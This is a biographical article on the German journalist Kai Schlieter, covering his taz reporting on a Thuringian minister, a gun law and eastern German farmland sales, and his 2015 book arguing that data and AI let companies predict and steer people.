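# Kai Schlieter: a German journalist's career and writing on artificial intelligence

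## Newspapers, editorial posts and subjects before AI

Kai Schlieter is a German journalist who worked for the Berlin newspaper taz and wrote *Die Herrschaftsformel* (roughly "the formula of rule"), a book on how artificial intelligence calculates and steers people. His earlier articles covered a politician's past, a gun law and a fight over farmland in the former East Germany.

taz is short for *die tageszeitung*, "the daily newspaper". It began in Berlin in 1978 as a left-wing alternative to the established press, and since 1992 a cooperative of its readers has owned it. By late 2025 the cooperative had more than 25,000 members. Readers of the website pay if they wish to, since there is no paywall, and since October 2025 only the Saturday edition has appeared in print. The paper's sympathies lie mostly with the Greens and the environmental movement, which is worth remembering when it takes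 the side of organic farmers against a ministry.

In his later work, Schlieter treats big data and machine learning as inseparable. Big data is the collection and analysis of very large sets of records, often about people's behaviour. Machine learning covers the methods by which a computer derives its rules from examples, so that nobody has to write them by hand. He argues that intelligence services could do nothing with their masses of data without learning software to make them manageable.

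That remark comes from *Many consider democracy for an outdated technology* (2015), an interview about the book in the German online magazine Telepolis. The magazine introduced Schlieter as a sociologist and taz editor, without naming a desk or a starting year. "Editor" probably translates the German *Redakteur*, an ordinary title for a staff journalist, who may write as much as edit. It does not mean editor-in-chief, a post other people held at taz throughout these years.

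In April 2008, a "K. Schlieter" co-wrote two articles in taz about Peter Krause, a Christian Democrat about to become minister of culture in the eastern state of Thuringia. Krause had worked for *Junge Freiheit*, a newspaper of the political right. The first article, written with G. Loewisch, juxtaposed that job with one of the new minister's duties, a leading role on the foundation council of the memorial at Buchenwald, the former Nazi concentration camp. The second, written with R. Bollmann and M. Bartsch, appeared on page three the next day and cited an expert who placed Krause in a "völkisch" (ethnic, blood-and-soil nationalist) right-wing bohemia.

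In May 2009 the same abbreviated name appeared in taz on a report about a new gun law, this time beside W. Schmidt and D. Schulz. The federal government had reached a compromise that dropped many of the restrictions it had planned. In its headline, taz called this a victory for the "Peng-Gang", the bang-bang gang. The bylines give only an initial, but the surname is uncommon and the newspaper is the same, so these three articles are very likely Schlieter's.

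### The farmland article of July 2014

On 21 July 2014 taz published "Die staatliche Enteignung" ("the expropriation by the state") under Schlieter's full name. The article is about a group of organic farmers in eastern Germany who had to give up their land. The summary under the headline blames the agriculture ministry and the successor to the Treuhand, the agency that privatised East Germany's state property after reunification, and says both wanted this outcome. It introduces the article as "the anatomy of a destruction".

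The successor, a state-owned company called BVVG (Bodenverwertungs- und -verwaltungs GmbH, or "land disposal and management"), took over the sale of farmland and forest from the Treuhand in 1992. In *Das Erbe der Bodenreform verteidigen, Flächen gemeinwohlorientiert verpachten*, a Left party motion to the German parliament, Latendorf, Lötzsch and colleagues describe privatisation as BVVG's legal mandate since its founding and trace almost all the land it still holds to expropriations. The "Bodenreform" in the title is the land reform that broke up the large estates in the Soviet occupation zone after the Second World War.

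Schlieter's headline is therefore more pointed in German than in translation. Germans use *Enteignung* (expropriation) for what happened to the estate owners in the 1940s, and the article applies it to what a federal company did to organic farmers some seventy years later. Taken literally, the word is probably too strong. If the farmers were BVVG's tenants, as its part in the story suggests, they lost the use of fields the state already owned, and letting a lease run out is not expropriation. BVVG could also argue that it was legally required to sell. But a farm that has built its business on rented fields can go under when the lease ends, and the standfirst calls this kind of ruin a destruction.

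According to the magazine Oya, BVVG announced in mid-2012 that it had sold 1.3 million hectares in its first twenty years and had another 350,000 to sell by 2025. It had therefore sold about four fifths of the land two years before Schlieter's article, and the dispute was over the rest. The average price of a hectare in eastern Germany rose from 3,800 euros in 2003 to 9,600 in 2012. In 2013 and 2014, a few sales in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Saxony-Anhalt went above 36,000 euros a hectare, which an ordinary farm could not easily match.

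Many of the new bidders were investors from other industries, who bought up farms and fields in the east from 2006 on, drawn by the privatisation and by subsidies for agriculture and renewable energy. The already large size of eastern farms also helped. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) showed the effect in *Land grab in eastern Germany*: many small farmers who still kept cattle after reunification had to sell, and the large landowners who took over their plots grew maize, sugar beet and rapeseed instead.

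DW's account and Schlieter's differ on whether the loss of the farms was intended. DW blames speculation, which it says government policies "seem to encourage". According to the taz standfirst, the ministry and BVVG wanted the farms to go. Rising prices and shrinking herds fit a policy of driving organic farmers out, but they fit equally well a policy of selling to the highest bidder without caring who went under. Only evidence from inside the two bodies, such as letters or the reasons given for refusing a particular lease, could show which policy it was.

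The rules did leave the authorities some room to spare a farm. BVVG's privatisation principles of 2010, in force when the article appeared, gave some tenants a right to buy their land directly and allowed protective leases of up to six years for farms whose survival was in danger. BVVG's *FMG 2024* (2024), a later set of rules, keeps the protective lease. It presumes that a farm is in danger if it has lost at least 20 per cent of its total area within six years through expiring BVVG leases, and the responsible authority of the federal state has to confirm the danger.

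A test of this kind also divides the decision between two offices. BVVG grants the lease, but only after the state's administration provides a confirmation, so each office may blame the other when a farmer is turned away. Schlieter's standfirst names a ministry and BVVG together, which is consistent with that division.

The complaint that the state favoured big farms over organic ones had appeared in taz before Schlieter took it up in 2014. In May 2003 Jörg Gerke argued in the paper that the finance minister, Hans Eichel, was giving away billions of euros to large agricultural businesses and would do better to support an organic farming programme with 35 million. In 1997, however, taz had reported that organic farming in the east was becoming successful. Schlieter wrote about particular farmers who had lost their fields and named the bodies held responsible.

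Federal policy later shifted in the farmers' favour. Jost Maurin reported in taz that in February 2022 the federal agriculture ministry, by then under Green leadership, wanted to keep a provisional halt on sales because the fields could serve conservation and organic farming. He also reported in taz that in November the governing coalition stopped most sales and decided that organic and other "sustainable" farms should lease most of the land. It would be rash to credit Schlieter's article with these changes, since eight years had passed, a different coalition was in office, and investors buying up farmland had become a political issue of its own.

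The farmland story and the articles of 2008 and 2009 show a recurring interest in institutional power, specifically that of the state. Krause was about to gain authority over a state's schools and a say over a concentration camp memorial. The gun law story covered a government retreating from its own plans. The 2014 farmland story dealt with what public bodies could do to people who depended on them for land. Several colleagues shared the earlier bylines, so the choice of subject may have owed as much to the news of the week as to Schlieter. Private companies became central in his 2015 book and in a report on a visit to the robot maker Kuka, which taz published in November 2016.

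## How Schlieter came to write about AI, and what the writing argues

By October 2015, fifteen months after the farmland article, Schlieter had written a book on artificial intelligence. His reason for choosing the subject is undocumented. The subject looks like an abrupt change from the reports on a minister and a gun law that taz ran in 2008 and 2009, but the timing is not very surprising. In 2013 Edward Snowden had disclosed how American and British intelligence services collected data on a mass scale, and Germans argued about it for years.

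Goodreads lists the subtitle of *Die Herrschaftsformel* as "Wie Künstliche Intelligenzen uns berechnen, steuern und unser Leben verändern" ("how artificial intelligences calculate us, steer us and change our lives"), while Telepolis apparently used the singular, "artificial intelligence". The plural fits the argument a little better, since Schlieter discusses many separate systems, including search engines, trading programs and police software.

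In both versions the machines do the steering, but in the interview Schlieter says that whoever can foresee what people will do can influence it and bend the future to suit himself. The ruler in the "formula of rule" is therefore a person or a company, and AI is the means. The German word for rule, *Herrschaft*, makes this a stronger claim than it may sound in English. Max Weber defined it as the chance that people will obey a command, and German sociologists still learn that definition. The rule Schlieter describes needs no command, and the people under it may not notice it.

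### From data to steering

Schlieter defines AI as the attempt to teach robots or software to act independently, so that they can navigate an unfamiliar environment and solve problems there. The environment is a street for a self-driving car and a mass of data for other systems. This definition includes search engines, and Schlieter's main example is Google, which he calls the largest AI company in the world. Every search trains the system to answer later ones better, and Google uses the searches to build mathematical models of what people like and want.

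Social media do the same with the rest of behaviour, turning it into data that a neural network can read. Schlieter calls the result the legibility of human beings. A neural network is a program, loosely modelled on the brain, that adjusts a large set of numbers until its answers fit the examples it has received. Schlieter is concerned with the conversion of every process into data that a machine can measure, and has little interest in whether machines will ever become conscious or copy human intelligence exactly.

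Schlieter says people are prisoners of their habits, which appear in data as patterns that make their future behaviour predictable and open to manipulation. As a result, he says, companies like Google know more about us than our best friends do. When the interviewer asked whether this was a little exaggerated, he replied that it was literally true, and that the companies probably know more about us than we know ourselves, because none of us can process that much data about our own lives.

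The first of these two claims is much easier to defend. A company that stores every search holds facts about people that their friends never heard and that they themselves have forgotten, and it doesn't need AI to do so. Forecasting what someone will do next is harder. Habit is a good guide to the weekly shopping or the route to work, but it is less reliable for rare decisions, such as leaving a job or changing one's vote, where steering people would matter most.

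As an example of prediction by public authorities, Schlieter cites the growing number of police forces, some of them German, that calculate where crimes are going to happen. A heading in the interview gives the general sequence: data, forecast, feedback, new data, new forecast. For burglary, the police might enter the places and times of past break-ins into the software. It would find a pattern, for instance that burglars tend to return to the same few streets within days, and mark the streets most at risk. Patrols would go there, and whatever they found or prevented would change the records used for the next forecast.

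How much this feedback loop distorts the records depends on the crime. Victims report burglaries wherever they live, so those records are reasonably independent of where police patrol. Officers, however, mostly find drug possession where they look for it, so a forecast can produce the arrests that seem to confirm it. That is a serious problem, but the example does little to support the claim about our innermost secrets, because a forecast about streets doesn't require a psychological profile of anyone.

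A forecast doesn't change anyone's behaviour by itself, so the argument also has to explain how prediction leads to steering. In *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* ("digital democracy instead of data dictatorship"), Helbing, Frey and colleagues explain this step through nudging, which means arranging a choice so that people tend towards one option while the others stay open. A form with a box already ticked is a nudge. Someone who also holds data on each person can pick the nudge most likely to work on that person. The nine experts, who include the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, share Schlieter's alarm on this point. They warn that nudging combined with personal data is a powerful instrument, and that society is heading straight for the remote control of its citizens by algorithms.

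### How strong the steering is

In the best-known attempt to measure this kind of influence, published in the same year as the interview, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson showed undecided voters search results ordered to favour one candidate. They concluded that manipulated rankings could sway 20 per cent or more of such voters, and as many as 80 per cent in some groups.

The Algorithm Accountability Lab (2017), a German research group around the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, rejected the calculation as mathematically flawed. It found that the 80 per cent figure came from multiple testing without a correction. Anyone who divides the participants into enough groups will find a large effect in one of them by chance. The lab put the effect in the data at 2 to 4 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent the experimenters had claimed.

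It added that 2 to 4 per cent could still decide an election in the United States, though probably not in Germany. The electoral systems probably explain the difference. In almost every American state the winner takes all the electoral votes, so a small shift in a close state can change who becomes president. German parties receive seats roughly in proportion to their votes, so a small shift usually moves only a few seats.

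This correction weakens the book's subtitle more than the argument in the interview. A system that changes the minds of a few people in a hundred does not "steer us" in any ordinary sense, and most individuals could ignore it. But without controlling any particular person, a company with hundreds of millions of users can make a great deal of money by influencing a few per cent of them, and a party can win a close election the same way. This weaker claim would have been easier for Schlieter to defend, and it still means that whoever sets the ranking has a lot of power.

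### Who gains power

Schlieter argues that possession of data determines who has power over whom. Data represent what people buy, how they behave and what risk they pose to an insurer or a lender, so they are useful to almost anyone. Collecting them has made human behaviour a commodity, and he considers the companies that trade in it the most powerful players today. He finds the usual comparison of data with oil too weak and prefers uranium, presumably because uranium is dangerous to store as well as valuable.

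Deleting records can be a way to exercise the same power. In January 2025 taz reported that one of Germany's oldest online magazines had removed everything it published before 2021, and cited Florian Rötzer, a former editor-in-chief of Telepolis, on the gaps this leaves in the digital memory. The magazine was very likely Telepolis, in which case the interview with Schlieter was deleted too. A machine translation of the interview into English remains on a blog, but it is rough. In one passage people cannot "litigate" their datasets, evidently a mistranslation of *prozessieren*, which can mean either "litigate" or "process".

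The political side of the argument appears in the interview's title, the remark that many consider democracy an outdated technology. Another heading is a warning about growing dependence on systems we no longer understand. That dependence is compatible with the idea of a ruler who uses AI to get his way, because people can exercise power through a system they don't understand. A lender, for example, can reject applicants based on a score without knowing how the software calculated it. The lender keeps the power to refuse, but no one can give the applicant a reason.

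If Schlieter is right that power comes from possessing data, telling people to be careful online would do little good, because companies would still hold the data. Effective remedies would have to limit what data companies may collect or how long they may keep it, or give other people access to it. A rule that forced companies to explain their software would help the rejected loan applicant, but it wouldn't change who owns the data.

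### Forecasts from 2015

Schlieter cited several studies according to which about half of all jobs could disappear within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and nowhere near half of all jobs have disappeared. He was more perceptive about which jobs were at risk. He said the losses would extend beyond manual labour, because seeing and understanding language are also forms of information processing, and machines were learning both.

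He also expected that talking to an artificial intelligence would soon be normal, as it now is. His evidence was a stuffed toy connected to an AI service. Children chatted with it and got sensible answers, and what they said went back to the service as data. Schlieter thought the purpose of the arrangement was to collect this data.

Schlieter's medical example has held up less well. He presented IBM's Watson as a system that could evaluate thousands of medical studies and propose treatments. With access to the right data, he thought, it could in principle become a universal problem solver, the old goal of AI research. Watson never became one, and IBM has since sold much of its health data business. The general-purpose systems that came much closer to that goal grew out of neural networks. In the same interview, Schlieter said that researchers regarded these networks as a revolution.

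### The visit to Kuka

Schlieter's definition of AI covered robots as well as software, and a year after the interview he wrote about robots. On 1 November 2016 taz published "Die Roboterfabrik" ("the robot factory"), his report on Kuka, an industrial robot maker in Augsburg, Bavaria. The newspaper announced it as a visit to a company that teaches robots to learn.

That phrase marks a change in robotics. Engineers had long spoken of "teaching" a robot, but they meant guiding its arm to a series of positions and saving them. The robot then repeated the same movement thousands of times, and would miss a part that lay a few centimetres out of place. A robot that learns works out its own movements from examples or from trial and error, and can cope with a part in a new position. It also needs a steady supply of data from the factory floor, so Schlieter's argument about who owns the data applies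 to it too.

In 2016, the Chinese appliance maker Midea "swallowed" Kuka, in the newspaper's word. Kaulfuhs-Berger (2025) recalls a major outcry in Germany, where people knew Midea, if at all, for air conditioners, microwaves and rice cookers. Kuka had supplied robots to Audi's plant in Changchun in 1998 and later opened branches and factories in China, all with little public attention. German firms had been selling robots to China for years, but people were upset that a Chinese firm was now buying the company that made them.

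The trade magazine All About Industries sees a clear strategy behind the takeover, going back to August 2015, when Midea bought its first 5.4 per cent of Kuka. Some of that may be hindsight, since a stake of that size commits a buyer to very little. But the magazine's description of a Midea washing-machine factory shows how far the company has gone since. A central "factory brain" controls all the processes and works with 14 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents send robots to particular jobs, or set how tightly a cobot (a robot built to work next to people) fastens a screw. The system also uses images from cameras on an injection moulding machine to decide on the next step.

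The few people still in the factory wear AI glasses that connect them to the same system. This is close to what Schlieter meant in 2015 by converting every process into data, with the workers as part of the process. The system affects them much more directly than a search engine affects its users, because a factory can tell its staff what to do. However, this is only one showpiece plant, and the description comes from a trade magazine.

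The benefits are less settled elsewhere. For a special issue on robotics, Digital Manufacturing Magazin (2026) asked 13 experts where AI already adds real value to industrial robots and what most limits their wider use.
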